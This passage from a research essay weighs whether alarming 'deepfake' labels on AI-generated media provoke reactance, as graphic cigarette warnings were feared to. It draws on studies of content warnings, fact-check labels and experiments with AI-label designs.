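Earlier experiments on behaviour had been small and discouraging. Brewer and colleagues' 2016 paper mentions two, with 56 and 202 smokers, and neither found a change in smoking. Studies of whole countries are much larger, though other tobacco policies often change at the same time. Most of the large national studies cited in the paper found more quit attempts or less smoking after the warnings were introduced, but some did not. Strong and colleagues cite an analysis of Canadian data that found a reduction in smoking and one of 60 countries that found none.

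Specialists mostly favour graphic warnings. Thrasher (2018), summarising a meeting of researchers funded by the US National Cancer Institute, reported that large pictorial warnings motivate people to try to quit smoking. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a systematic review, concluded that pictures of harm covering at least half the packet raise perceived risk and intentions to quit. The review also warned that these pictures can create reactance in some smokers, and recommended testing pictures that show the benefits of quitting.

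These judgements are not fully independent, because several of the same researchers worked on the largest meta-analysis, the Brewer trial and the studies of why its pictures worked. Much of the evidence on behaviour also comes from that one trial. There is fairly good evidence that well-chosen pictures lead more smokers to try to quit than small text warnings do, but it is much less certain that they lead many more to stop for good.

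Reactance probably makes graphic warnings somewhat less effective, so the weak version of step 2 is plausible. The best estimate of the loss is about 0.1 SD of intention to quit, which may be too high if some smokers resented the warnings because they had already decided not to quit. The strong version fails as a general claim. In the one trial that compared graphic warnings with plain text and measured both reactance and quit attempts, the warning that provoked more reactance was also more effective. Hall and colleagues still advise that, when two warnings arouse similar levels of fear and other negative emotions, the one that provokes less reactance may be the better choice.

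## Where the comparison between cigarettes and fabricated media holds and breaks

The case against threatening AI labels depends on its third step, that these labels resemble graphic cigarette warnings in the relevant ways. Reactance is stronger when people value the threatened freedom more and when the threat is more severe. The analogy therefore holds to the extent that an AI label threatens something viewers value as much as smokers value smoking, and threatens it as severely as cigarette warnings do.

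### Six points of comparison

| | Cigarette warning | AI label | Reactance to the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person should do | Give up an addictive habit | Doubt one item | Less likely |
| Who suffers the harm | Mainly the smoker | The viewer, the people shown and anyone who receives the item | Less likely over sharing, otherwise similar |
| How certain the warning is | Beyond serious dispute | Sometimes wrong about the item | More likely |
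| Feasible response | Quitting, which often fails | Disbelieving the item | Less likely |
| Who issues it | A government, on every packet | Often a platform, on selected posts | More likely |
| How often people see it | Thousands of times a year | Depends on the feed | Uncertain |

The most important difference is what people give up when they heed the warning. A smoker gives up a daily source of relief that is hard to replace, while a viewer who accepts a label on the fabricated bridge picture loses a belief that may be only seconds old.

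Preventing harm to other people justifies a label on fabricated media more fully than it justifies a cigarette warning. Smokers can say that their lungs are their own business, but it is harder to say that about sending friends a fake disaster. A good justification may not prevent reactance, though. In *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* (Sittenthaler, Steindl and Jonas, 2015), 57 students imagined trying to rent a flat. Reactance averaged 3.84 on a five-point scale when the landlord refused them because they were students and gave no further reason, and 3.78 when he explained that earlier student tenants had caused him trouble. With about 19 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the explanation. Reactance averaged 2.19 among students who imagined getting the flat, so disappointment may explain part of the gap between them and those who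 were refused.

An AI label is also easier to dispute than a cigarette warning, because it is a claim about one file and may be false. Viewers who have seen platforms make mistakes can cite them to reject a label they doubt or merely resent. Vaguer wording may not help, since Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026) linked ambiguous AI labels to discomfort over conflicting information, which led people to disengage from the content.

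Quitting smoking is hard even when the packet offers help. Australia's graphic warnings carried the number of a telephone quitline, but smokers who called it still had to quit, and few smokers recalled the number's presence. *Smokers' recall of Australian graphic cigarette packet warnings* found that only 9% to 12% mentioned the quitline unprompted when asked about the new warnings in the following three years. Disbelieving a picture takes almost no effort, so viewers have less reason to defend themselves against a label that advises it.

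AI labels may do worse than cigarette warnings because of who issues them. The law puts warnings on every cigarette packet, whereas a platform labels only some posts, and users may suspect a political motive. *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, 2015) describes research in which people rationalised restrictions that were certain to take effect but reacted against those that might not. A label that a company could withdraw after complaints is closer to the uncertain kind. A uniform legal duty to label, such as the EU's, might come to seem as settled as cigarette warnings.

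A warning label can still work when readers distrust its issuer. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) compared warnings attributed to the platform, other users, fact-checkers and AI. All four reduced trust in false information relative to a control group. Warnings attributed to AI were modestly more effective than the rest, and clearly more effective among people who had little trust in news organisations. Platforms might therefore reduce resentment by attributing warnings to a different source, though the experiment did not compare how much anger the warnings caused.

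Exposure is the hardest point to compare. A person who smokes a packet a day could see the warning 7,300 times a year, Noar and colleagues calculate. For *Encounters with Visual Misinformation and Labels Across Platforms* (Saltz, Leibowicz and Wardle, 2020), 23 Americans spent a week recording striking images and any platform labels they saw. Only 14 of their 121 entries included a label. Feeds now contain far more AI-generated material, so a similar study today could find many more labels. If labels became as common as cigarette warnings, boredom might be a bigger problem than anger. Smokers in India interviewed for *Association Between Cigarette and Bidi Purchase Behavior (Loose vs Pack)* said they had grown used to the warnings and tended to ignore them.

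### Which freedom a label could threaten

*Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists three freedoms that a persuasive message can threaten: holding a position, changing it, and declining to take one. Someone who sees the bridge picture may want, more specifically, to look at it, share it, judge it unaided, or go on believing something they want to be true.

Only a warning screen interferes with viewing, and neither a screen nor a caption stops people from sharing unless the platform also blocks or slows reposts. But friends will see the label too, which makes sharing more embarrassing. Someone who had planned to post the picture could feel pressured not to, even though they still can.

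Users most clearly raise the freedom to judge content for themselves. Some participants in a study by Saltz and colleagues thought platform labels were patronising and interfered with their ability to understand content for themselves, while others wanted more labels. The researchers deliberately recruited people who used low-credibility news sites, so resentment was probably more common among participants than among users in general. The labels discussed were also mostly about false or manipulated content, and such harm-based wording, even in small grey type, may be more provocative than "AI-generated". According to *Receptive to an authoritative voice?*, people feel a greater threat to their freedom when they perceive a stronger intention to correct them.

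Viewers may also reject a label because they want to keep a belief. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* treats this reluctance to change as a separate motive from threatened freedom, and the two call for different remedies. Suppose a fabricated video shows a bridge collapsing, and a friend mentions, without any pressure, that the bridge is still standing. A viewer who believes the friend but rejects the platform's label is probably objecting to the pressure. One who rejects both is defending the belief, and a gentler label would not help much.

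### Where the anger goes

Viewers who are angry about a labelled fake may be angry at the label itself, because they find it ugly or insulting, or at the platform or authority that applied it. They may also blame the person who posted the item or whoever made the fake. Anger at the maker gives viewers a reason to reject the fake, but if they are angry at the label or its issuer, they have a reason to reject the warning instead.

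A label on a fake can present the viewer as the victim of someone else's trick. A warning on a cigarette packet cannot easily do the same. Smokers could blame the manufacturer, but they chose its product and many enjoy it, and a photograph of a diseased lung directs attention to their own behaviour.

A viewer who is furious with whoever faked the bridge picture may report a lot of anger, and researchers could mistake it for reactance to the label unless they also ask whom the viewer is angry with.

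Threatening words might help direct anger at whoever made the content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes earlier research in which people understood "AI-generated" correctly but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that content was intentionally misleading. People may therefore read "Danger: deepfake" partly as an accusation, which is useful if the maker intended to deceive but unfair if not.

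Two sets of experiments on political media suggest that viewers sometimes blame the maker, though not reliably. Scott Brennen of New York University described the first in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). His team showed people advertisements for invented candidates, with or without an AI label. Labels on attack advertisements lowered people's opinion of the attacker but did not change their opinion of the candidate under attack. Brennen calls this a backfire because it hurts the advertiser, but it is a desirable result for anyone worried about fakes. The effects were small, partly because many viewers missed the labels.

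Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, found widespread disapproval but no such penalty. About 68% of the 1,199 Americans they surveyed regarded deepfakes that attack an opponent as a violation of campaign norms. Yet in an experiment with 4,451 people, telling participants about deceptive AI use by one party's candidates did not significantly lower that party's favourability, even among its opponents. Opinions of a national party are probably much harder to shift than opinions of an unknown candidate whose advertisement is on the screen. In another of their experiments, reading about deceptive uses raised support for halting AI development from 29% to 38%, so some of the anger may be directed at the technology rather than the person who used it.

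The person who posts AI-generated media may not have made it. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* notes that fans made many of the AI videos that helped Californian candidate Spencer Pratt gain prominence, and that he shared many of them. When the maker of a fake is anonymous, the only visible person to blame may be a friend who shared it in good faith.

### A warning that seems meant for other people

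Viewers may not take a label personally. In *The (Un)desirable shield*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,373 people in the United States about warning labels on AI-generated political disinformation in the 2024 presidential election. They were studying the third-person effect, the tendency to believe that media influence other people more than oneself. Exposure to the labels was associated with larger perceived effects on both respondents themselves and the general public, and Wei and colleagues interpret their results as support for the third-person effect in this setting.

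In a related paper, *Regulating the Other Side*, the same team (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,739 Americans and found that people thought the labels influenced others more than themselves, whether the others were in their own party or the opposing one.

Viewers who think a warning is meant for other people have less reason to feel that it threatens their freedom, which should reduce reactance. They also have less reason to heed it, as the extended parallel process model predicts. Smokers can likewise exempt themselves from a warning, for instance by deciding that lung cancer doesn't run in their family. Such viewers are therefore more likely to ignore the warning than to react against it, although some may feel insulted that the platform treats them as gullible.

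That last reaction may be limited, because people do not always think themselves immune to fakes. In *We Are Equally Vulnerable?* (Fu and Li, 2026), questionnaire respondents recognised that AI-generated misinformation easily influenced them too. The two surveys above were about labels rather than fakes, though, and someone could admit to being easy to fool and still believe that labels mostly change other people's minds.

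The surveys also give a reason to be careful with opinion polls on labelling. Wei and colleagues found that people who perceived larger effects on others supported restrictive policies more, but perceived effects on oneself were not associated with greater support for regulation. Among the Republicans in Zhang and colleagues' survey, the perceived effect on the other side was the strongest predictor of support for restrictions. Voters may therefore favour strong labels with their opponents in mind and respond differently when one appears on a post they like. Neither survey can show how they would respond, since both recorded what people thought the labels did.

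### Five cases

Suppose a satirist makes a clip of a mayor cutting a ribbon while the new bridge collapses behind him. The clip poses no danger to viewers who get the joke, and a red "Danger: deepfake" sign would suggest that they might not have understood it. They would be annoyed at the platform and gain little protection. A small "AI-generated" caption avoids most of this annoyance and still helps someone who sees the clip later without its context. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act similarly adapts its disclosure duty for evidently artistic, fictional or satirical works.

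A fake that flatters the viewer's party, such as a picture of its leader pulling survivors from wreckage, is the closest match to the cigarette packet. The viewer likes the picture, may already have shared it, and does not want to be angry with a maker on their own side, so the platform is the obvious target for their anger. Even then, viewers may not resist the label. In Brennen's experiment, labels lowered people's opinions of candidates from their own party but not of those from the other party, the reverse of what his team had predicted. However, the candidates were invented, so people had little loyalty to them.

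Now suppose the fake attacks the viewer's party by showing the same leader laughing at the wreckage. The label confirms the viewer's hope that the scene is fake, and any anger will probably be directed at whoever made or posted it. An alarming label threatens no freedom this viewer cares about. The danger is that the viewer would accept the same label just as readily on a genuine photograph.

An artist who has used AI in a drawing of the bridge has much more at stake than the audience. The label affects how others see the artist's skill and honesty, and its wording may misdescribe the work. One of the creators LeeYouk and Karahalios interviewed recalled a backlash against an animator who had used AI only to adjust colours. Another had not disclosed small AI edits, fearing that viewers would assume the whole post was artificial and scroll past. A threatening label would make disclosure more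 harmful to artists and give them more reason to hide their use of AI.

The artist's followers might share the resentment. Psychologists call this vicarious reactance, a reaction to seeing somebody else's freedom restricted. It seems to require some thought, because Steindl and colleagues describe an experiment in which people felt less of it while memorising a seven-digit number. Devoted followers may stop to think about the label's unfairness, but someone scrolling quickly probably won't.

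In the last case, a platform labels a real photograph of a collapsed bridge as AI-generated, and the photographer is right to object. When Meta's "Made with AI" label began appearing on ordinary photographs in 2024, the cause was often a marker that editing software had added to the file. Removing a "tiny speck" with an AI tool could trigger the label, according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*. PetaPixel's *Meta is ‘Evaluating’ After Backlash Against Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tags* (2024) attributes the anger partly to photographers associating generative AI with companies training on their work without permission.

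When a platform wrongly labels a real photograph as AI-generated, most viewers cannot check and may believe the label. Anger is more likely among the few who know the photograph is real, and more alarming wording would make each mistake more offensive. *Observing the restriction of another person* explains that people can restore a threatened freedom indirectly by refusing another request from the same authority. A wrongly accused photographer might therefore dismiss the platform's accurate labels on other people's pictures.

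### How much of the tobacco evidence carries over

Supporters of the analogy can point out that reactance theory is not specific to tobacco or addiction. Bünzli and colleagues produced reactance with pictures in climate appeals, so neither disease nor nicotine is necessary. Some social media users already describe labels as an attack on their right to judge for themselves. Platforms also choose which posts to label, which gives users a grievance that smokers do not have. A longtime partisan may care about a picture nearly as much as a smoker cares about a cigarette. If such people share a large proportion of political fakes, their resistance would matter more than their numbers suggest.

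Most viewers, however, have no comparable freedom to defend, because few people want to be deceived in the way that smokers want to smoke. A label that exposes a fake helps them avoid deception, which they were already trying to do. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* identifies concern about deception as a separate motive for resistance, and reports that warning people about an attempt to persuade them encourages counterarguments. A label on a fake could work as such a warning and lead the viewer to resist the bridge picture, whereas the cigarette analogy predicts resistance to the label.

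The research on reactance also covers a narrower range of situations than the theory does. All 35 studies in Ma and colleagues' meta-analysis of forceful language concerned personal health. Petrova reports that the team excluded behaviour that benefits others, such as organ donation, to keep people's motives consistent. Judging a picture in a feed is surely even less like smoking than organ donation is. The climate experiments widen the range, but they too concerned appeals for personal sacrifice. Bünzli and colleagues cite a Swiss survey in which only 40% of people were willing to give up their car.

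For viewers with no stake in the picture, the differences seem to matter more than the similarities, and strong reactance is unlikely. The analogy fits much better for people who posted the item, made it or badly want it to be true. Even a perfect analogy would not show that threatening labels fail, because smokers resented graphic warnings more than text warnings but still made more attempts to quit when shown the graphic ones.

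## Reactance to content warnings and fact-check labels

Film advisories, blurred images and fact-checkers' labels are closer to AI labels than cigarette warnings are, because they also appear on media and are meant to change how people respond to it. Critics worry that advising people not to look will make them more eager to look, and that calling a claim false will make people who believe it hold that belief more firmly.

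### Forbidden fruit and tainted fruit

In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack published three experiments that tested two rival theories about warnings on violent television films. According to the forbidden fruit theory, a warning attracts viewers because it challenges their freedom to watch, while in the tainted fruit theory it puts them off by implying that the film could harm them. College students read one-paragraph descriptions of invented films, with or without a label.

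The results supported the forbidden fruit hypothesis, according to Wren's *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*, a short summary of the paper. Warnings made students more interested in the violent films, especially when they came from the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesperson on public health. In the second experiment, films with warnings particularly appealed to students high in trait reactance, who agreed with statements like "if I am told what to do, I often do the opposite". The third experiment compared an information label, "this film contains some violence", with a warning that added "viewer discretion is advised". Students were more interested in the films with the warning.

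Both labels in Bushman and Stack's third experiment mentioned the violence, so a taste for violence cannot explain the difference. "AI-generated" is like their information label. "Do not believe or share this" puts more pressure on viewers than their warning label, whose extra words only hinted at how viewers should behave. The personality scale in the second experiment shows which students the warnings attracted, but it doesn't measure whether the labels made them feel pressured.

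Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, doubted that the forbidden fruit effect would occur outside the laboratory. Of the nine earlier experiments they listed on films, television, music and games, five had found the effect, two had found it only among boys or with one rating system, and two had found none. In most of the nine, participants knew little about the product and saw a very prominent label. Bushman and Stack, for example, printed their warnings in capitals and surrounded them with asterisks.

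Gosselt and colleagues showed 657 Dutch pupils, aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15, full-size covers of real DVDs or games. Any age ratings and pictograms for violence, sex and bad language appeared in their normal size and position, and the pupils scored the products' attractiveness on ten-point scales. Products with an age rating above the pupil's age scored 6.01 on average, and those without an age rating scored 6.00. The warning pictograms made products slightly less attractive to the younger group, lowering the average from 6.45 to 6.12, a tainted fruit effect. Pupils who scored high on both trait reactance and sensation seeking were no more attracted to the restricted products than to the others. The sample was large enough to almost certainly detect an effect of the average size found in earlier research on young people.

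The difference may depend on how much people can see besides the warning. A viewer who sees the fabricated bridge picture with a caption can also look at the picture, just as the Dutch pupils could look at the rest of the DVD cover. A screen that hides the picture leaves the viewer with a prominent warning and almost no other information, much as in the experiments that found a forbidden-fruit effect.

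### Trigger warnings and blurred images

A trigger warning tells people that the material ahead may bring up distressing memories or emotions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2024) pooled the experiments on whether such warnings help. It found only 12 suitable studies, all published since 2018, and excluded general advisories such as film age ratings, as The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings* explains. Most of the studies recorded only immediate reactions.

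*Caution*, a meta-analysis from the Association for Psychological Science, examined how warnings affect emotion, avoidance and comprehension. In five studies, people who read a warning felt more anxious before seeing the material, but in nine studies the warning made no difference to how distressed they felt afterwards. In the five studies that measured avoidance, people looked at the material about as often with a warning as without one, though some results suggested that warnings could increase engagement in particular circumstances. The meta-analysis did not cover reactance, so it cannot show whether anyone resented the warnings.

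Bridgland and colleagues noted that trigger warnings typically describe a distressing reaction without explaining how to reduce it. Such warnings convey threat without efficacy, which fear-appeal theories predict will work poorly. Experiments in Simister's thesis, *Beyond the blur* (2024), support that explanation. People told how to distract themselves or think about an image differently found it less distressing than people given no instructions.

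Instagram blurs some graphic images behind a "sensitive content" screen, which is the closest existing parallel to a screen over the bridge picture. *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi, 2023) found in two studies that 80% to 85% of participants wanted to uncover a screened image or chose to do so. People with more severe symptoms of conditions such as depression were no more likely to leave it covered. *To look or not to look* (Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi, 2024) placed several screens among ordinary images, and many participants kept uncovering them after the first. *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (Flinders University, 2025) reported a study outside the laboratory, in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary of the trigger warnings they saw over a week. Nearly 90% of those who saw one looked at the content anyway.

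Without a screen, everyone who scrolled past would have seen the image, so a screen that 15% to 20% of people leave in place reduces exposure. These figures do not show that screens attract people, because only a comparison with a neutral "Tap to load" screen could reveal a forbidden fruit effect.

Curiosity explains at least part of the clicking. Participants in Simister's research most strongly endorsed reasons related to finding something out, such as being "eager to learn what the image was". Simister then added a description of the hidden image to some screens, and people uncovered those least often. The description didn't make the screen any less restrictive, so it should have made little difference if people had clicked only to assert their freedom. It could have reduced clicking by satisfying curiosity or by making the image sound unpleasant (a "tainted fruit" effect), but neither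 explanation involves reactance.

*Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2025) reports an experiment in which most participants still uncovered an image even when its screen briefly described it. Brief descriptions caused no extra anxiety there, although detailed ones did. For example, a screen could say "AI-generated image of a bridge collapse" instead of "Danger: deepfake", which doesn't describe what the image shows.

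Clicking through also matters less for a fake than for a photograph of a corpse, which can distress a vulnerable person who looks at it. A screen over the bridge picture still works if the viewer looks but doesn't believe it. Research on trigger warnings and blurred images doesn't measure belief, but research on fact-checking does.

### Labels that dispute a claim

Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, provide the largest body of evidence. They first surveyed 1,000 people to validate a measure of trust in fact-checkers, then pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants judged a mix of true and false news posts. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to see either no labels or warnings on most of the false posts.

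| Group | Reduction in belief in false posts | Reduction in intention to share them |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 27.6% | 24.7% |
| People with low trust in fact-checkers | 12.9% | 16.7% |

The figures in the table are relative reductions, taken from *Fact-checking works* (2024) by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es. If average belief in a false post were 50 out of 100 without a label, the warning would lower it to about 36 overall and to about 44 among people with low trust. Low trust roughly halved the effect on belief but did not reverse it.

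Martel and Rand measured trust rather than reactance, but people who distrust fact-checkers would be expected to resent their warnings most. Any resentment they felt was not strong enough to cancel the labels' benefit. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports two explanations from the research team. People may believe a particular label while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general, or they may avoid sharing a labelled post to protect their reputation. The second can explain the drop in sharing but not the drop in belief. *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) suggests that politically engaged Republicans may also express distrust because they have learned that their side does, rather than from deep conviction.

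Platforms report similar results, but these results are harder to interpret. According to Maldita.es, Meta's figures for Facebook and Instagram show that at least 53% of Europeans about to share disinformation change their minds when a fact-checker's warning appears. Some of them might have stopped at any pop-up that asked them to confirm.

### When "disputed" tags raised belief

The best-known result on the other side comes from *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments* (Blanchar and Norris, 2024), which tested the "disputed" tags that Twitter had attached to Donald Trump's false claims that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. In the study, 1,078 American adults saw four of Trump's tweets, either with or without the tags, and rated how true each one was on a seven-point scale. They also answered ten factual questions about American politics.

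In *Disputed tags on election misinformation can backfire among Trump supporters*, Dolan (2024) found that tags made the tweets seem truer to Trump voters who knew a lot about politics and to those who had initially doubted that there was fraud. The tags had little effect on Biden voters, who already thought the tweets false, and a marginal effect in the intended direction on people who had voted for a third party or not at all. Because the comparison group saw no tags, the increases among these Trump voters were full boomerang effects, meaning that they believed the tweets more than they would have without a label. Broader beliefs about election fraud hardly changed.

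Blanchar and Norris suggested two explanations, reactance and cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of meeting information that contradicts one's beliefs), but tested neither. A simpler possibility is that Trump voters took "disputed" to mean only that somebody disagreed with Trump. Well-informed supporters knew that already, and if they distrusted whoever was disagreeing, they might even have counted the tag in Trump's favour. The increase among sceptical Trump voters is harder to explain as defending a belief, because they had little belief in fraud.

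An earlier experiment with similar tags found no such increase. Lees, McCarter and Sarno (2022), in *Twitter's Disputed Tags May Be Ineffective at Reducing Belief in Fake News*, showed 318 Americans 30 political headlines: ten true, ten false and ten false with a "disputed" tag. The tags had no detectable effect on belief among participants of any party. They reduced Democrats' willingness to share false headlines but not Republicans'. Republicans believed the tagged headlines more than Democrats did, but not the untagged false ones. However, every participant saw the same ten headlines tagged, so those headlines may have appealed more to Republicans even without the tags.

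### A direct measure of reactance to labels

Zhang (2024), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Social Media Warning Labels*, also asked people how they felt about the labels, which these experiments did not. In March 2022, Zhang recruited 229 American adults online, split them into three groups of about 76, and showed them all a tweet falsely claiming that immigrants were stealing 20% of the country's jobs. One group saw the tweet with a label calling the claim false, another with a neutral label inviting them to learn about US immigration and government policy, and the third with no label.

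On average, neither label detectably changed how credible people found the tweet or how willing they were to share it. Participants who had seen a label also rated three statements measuring reactance from 1 to 7, such as "Twitter is using warning labels to force its opinions on me". The average rating was 4.91, above the midpoint of 4. Each additional point of reactance was associated with a credibility rating for the tweet that was 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale.

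Zhang concluded that reactance to the labels increased belief in the tweet, but the evidence is only correlational, as in the vaccination experiment. The statements measuring reactance concern Twitter's labels in general, so people hostile to immigration may have already agreed with them before the experiment, and may also have been more likely to believe the tweet. Reactance had a correlation of 0.60 with negative attitudes to immigrants, which fits this explanation.

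Because people received the labels at random, a better test is whether the labels' effects varied with people's views. Zhang's statistical model estimates that the "false" label changed credibility by −1.27 plus 0.23 for each point on a seven-point scale of negative attitudes to immigrants, and that the neutral label changed it by −1.53 plus 0.31 for each point. The table applies these formulas to people at the average attitude (4.94) and one standard deviation (1.20) above and below it.

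| Attitude to immigrants | Effect of the "false" label on credibility | Effect of the neutral label on credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Less negative (3.74) | −0.41 | −0.37 |
| Average (4.94) | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| More negative (6.14) | +0.14 | +0.37 |

Both labels worked on people with milder views and may have backfired on those with the most hostile views. The evidence that the labels' effect varied with attitude is moderately good for the neutral label (p = 0.012) and weak for the "false" label (p = 0.04). These tests only assess how the effect varied with attitude, so they do not show that the increases in the bottom row are real.

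The estimated increase was larger for the polite, neutral label than for the blunt one, the opposite of what we would expect if pressure caused the increases. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. The neutral label may also have confused people, since it never called the tweet false and could have looked like a link to more information about a real problem. Zhang nevertheless recommends less threatening language, which is reasonable given reactance theory but isn't supported by this comparison.

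### Reactance or partisan disbelief

Even without a measure of perceived threat, an experiment can help to separate reactance from partisan disbelief if the two explanations make different predictions.

*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* compared warnings attributed to different sources. People who distrusted news organisations responded less than others did to warnings from fact-checkers, other users or the platform, but warnings attributed to an AI tool worked well on them. Their resistance looks more like distrust of the source than reactance, because people who objected mainly to being told what to believe should have resisted the AI tool's warning too. However, an AI tool may also have seemed less domineering than a company that can close accounts. Political leaning made no reliable difference in that experiment.

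In *Stop the Spread*, Cozac, Mende and colleagues (2025) tested a more threatening label, a red stop sign with a caution against spreading false information. In one experiment, 937 Americans saw a post falsely claiming that climate change would put Miami and New York under water within 18 months, a claim more likely to appeal to liberals. In another, 971 people saw a post claiming that thousands of scientists rejected the consensus on climate change, a claim more likely to appeal to conservatives. Half of each sample saw the stop sign, and everyone rated how likely they were to like, comment on or share the post.

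The sign discouraged liberals from engaging with the first post and conservatives from engaging with the second. It had little effect on people whose politics clashed with the post, probably because they did not want to engage with it anyway. If partisan disbelief or reactance were at work, people who like the claim should resist the sign most, but the sign worked best on them. Cozac and colleagues also measured reactance and found that it did not explain the sign's effect in any of their four experiments, though lower trust in the post helped explain it in three.

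This result may differ from the one for Trump voters because the claims were different. Trump's supporters had heard about election fraud for months, and many had made up their minds. Few participants in the climate experiments probably had a settled view on a petition that the researchers had made up. Most AI fakes are new to the people who see them, so reactions to a label on the bridge picture would probably be closer to those in the climate experiments. If a fake illustrates a story people already believe, reactions to its label would be closer to those for the election tweets.

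The stop sign's one unwelcome effect was to make the most liberal participants more inclined to share the climate-denial post as a warning to others. A threatening label on the bridge picture might likewise lead well-meaning viewers to share it.

### Whether the wording or the person makes the difference

Cozac and colleagues tested whether people resist a warning less when it is worded to suit their values, in an experiment with 1,191 people and the climate-denial post. The tailored warning put an American flag on the stop sign and urged viewers to "be loyal to our leaders who defend America's online environment". Among people highly sceptical of climate change, average engagement was 4.22 without a warning, 3.39 with the standard sign and 3.31 with the tailored one. Both signs reduced engagement, but the difference between them could be due to chance. All the warnings featured a stop sign,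 so the experiment cannot show whether a plain grey caption would have worked as well.

In *WARNING This Contains Misinformation*, Kaufman, Broukhim and Haupt (2025) surveyed 132 online workers and 112 students about tags on misleading content. Attitudes and self-described behaviour varied with political orientation, trust in medical scientists and the need for cognitive closure (a preference for definite answers over ambiguity). The researchers hope that platforms will use such findings to personalise their tags. But self-reports are weak evidence of how people would respond to tags, as the contrast with Martel and Rand's distrustful participants suggests.

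Wording can also change what a label claims. Jamieson, Hara and Akiyama (2025), in *Flagging Emotional Manipulation*, tested warnings about manipulative content in an experiment with 945 Americans, who saw true and false posts about health. Reactions differed by type of label. A warning about manipulative language may be easier to accept than a "false" label, because readers can check the language for themselves. But such a warning can also be correct on a post whose facts are true, and a reader who takes it to mean the post is false will be misled.

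### How often labels backfire

Boomerang effects on belief appear rare. Martel and Rand found none on average in their pooled experiments, even among people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers. Zhang cites a 2019 study by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter that looked for backfire across 52 political issues and found that people generally heeded corrections, even those that contradicted their beliefs. The increases in belief among some Trump voters, and perhaps among Zhang's most hostile participants, occurred only in subgroups and concerned divisive political claims. Researchers who examine many subgroups will find some increases by chance, so these results need to be replicated before a platform relies on them.

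Averages could still hide a small group that reacts badly. If a label lowered belief by ten points among 90% of viewers and raised it by ten points among the other 10%, average belief would fall by eight points and the label would look like a success. That would matter if the 10% did most of the sharing. Kreps, Kriner and Christenson (2020), in *When Twitter fact-checks Trump's tweets, it polarizes Americans even more*, raised the related concern that labels can widen the gap between parties.

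Facebook stopped using "disputed" tags in 2017, saying they were ineffective and could backfire, although Lees and colleagues argue that there is little evidence backfire effects are real. Twitter later replaced its own "disputed" tags with labels such as "misleading", which it said would give more context. "Misleading" is blunter than "disputed", and readers at least learn what is wrong with the post.

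## Experiments comparing threatening and neutral AI labels

People may respond differently to AI labels than to fact-checkers' labels, because most AI labels describe how a picture was made rather than dispute a claim. Several teams have tested AI labels directly, mostly on fabricated images and videos. Some of these labels were red, worded as hazards or explicit about harm. The harsher labels usually worked about as well as the neutral ones, or better. They worked less well in one experiment, possibly because of reactance, though there is a simpler explanation.

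### Red labels and the word "deepfake"

Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Synthetic Content*, came closest to comparing a red "Danger: deepfake" sign with a small grey caption. In August 2024 they recruited 911 people online and randomly assigned each to one of ten label designs or to no label. Everyone saw the same eight social media posts, half with fabricated or AI-edited images and half with real photographs. One fabricated picture showed Angela Merkel and Vladimir Putin dancing, and its real counterpart showed them shaking hands. In the label groups, every post carried the label, including those with real photographs.

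Designs 1, 2 and 3 combined red icons with hazard wording. Design 1 placed a red warning icon and the words "Deepfake content" over part of the image. Designs 6 and 9 said "Made with AI", and design 10 listed details of how the image had been made. For each image, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to believe that AI had created or significantly altered it. People in the label groups also rated their trust in the label.

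| Label | Belief that AI made or altered the image | Increase over no label | Trust in the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.90 | | |
| Design 1 (red, "Deepfake content") | 3.22 | 0.23 SD | 3.20 |
| Design 2 (red, hazard wording) | 3.21 | 0.23 SD | 3.24 |
| Design 3 (red, hazard wording) | 3.29 | 0.28 SD | 3.14 |
| Design 6 ("Made with AI", diamond icon) | 3.46 | 0.42 SD | 3.15 |
| Design 9 ("Made with AI", at the bottom) | 3.50 | 0.45 SD | 3.22 |
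| Design 10 (details of origin) | 3.26 | 0.27 SD | 3.44 |

Compared with no label, the red labels all made people more likely to think that AI was involved, but they had little more than half the effect of the milder "Made with AI" label. This is a boomerang effect only in comparison with the milder label.

Gamage and colleagues blamed the word "deepfake", which participants found unclear. One participant complained that the label "did not mention AI", and another thought that either a person or an AI could have made a deepfake. The results fit this explanation better than they fit reactance. The survey question asked about AI, so people who saw "Made with AI" could practically read the answer off the label, but those who saw "Deepfake content" had to make the connection themselves. Design 10 was neutral in tone but did not make AI's role obvious, and it did no better than the red labels.

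Average trust was almost the same for the three red designs (3.19) and the two that said "Made with AI" (3.18), although people who resist a label should also distrust it. Design 4 has the lowest average in the paper's table, 3.00, but according to the paper's text, design 1 was the least trusted. In the table, design 1 scored slightly higher than "Made with AI" with the diamond icon.

Some of the distrust was also justified, because half the labels were wrong. One participant who saw design 6 wrote that they had seen the images before and knew that not all were fake. Accurate labels might therefore have earned more trust. The main measure has a related flaw, since it counts a label as effective when it persuades someone that a real photograph was AI-generated.

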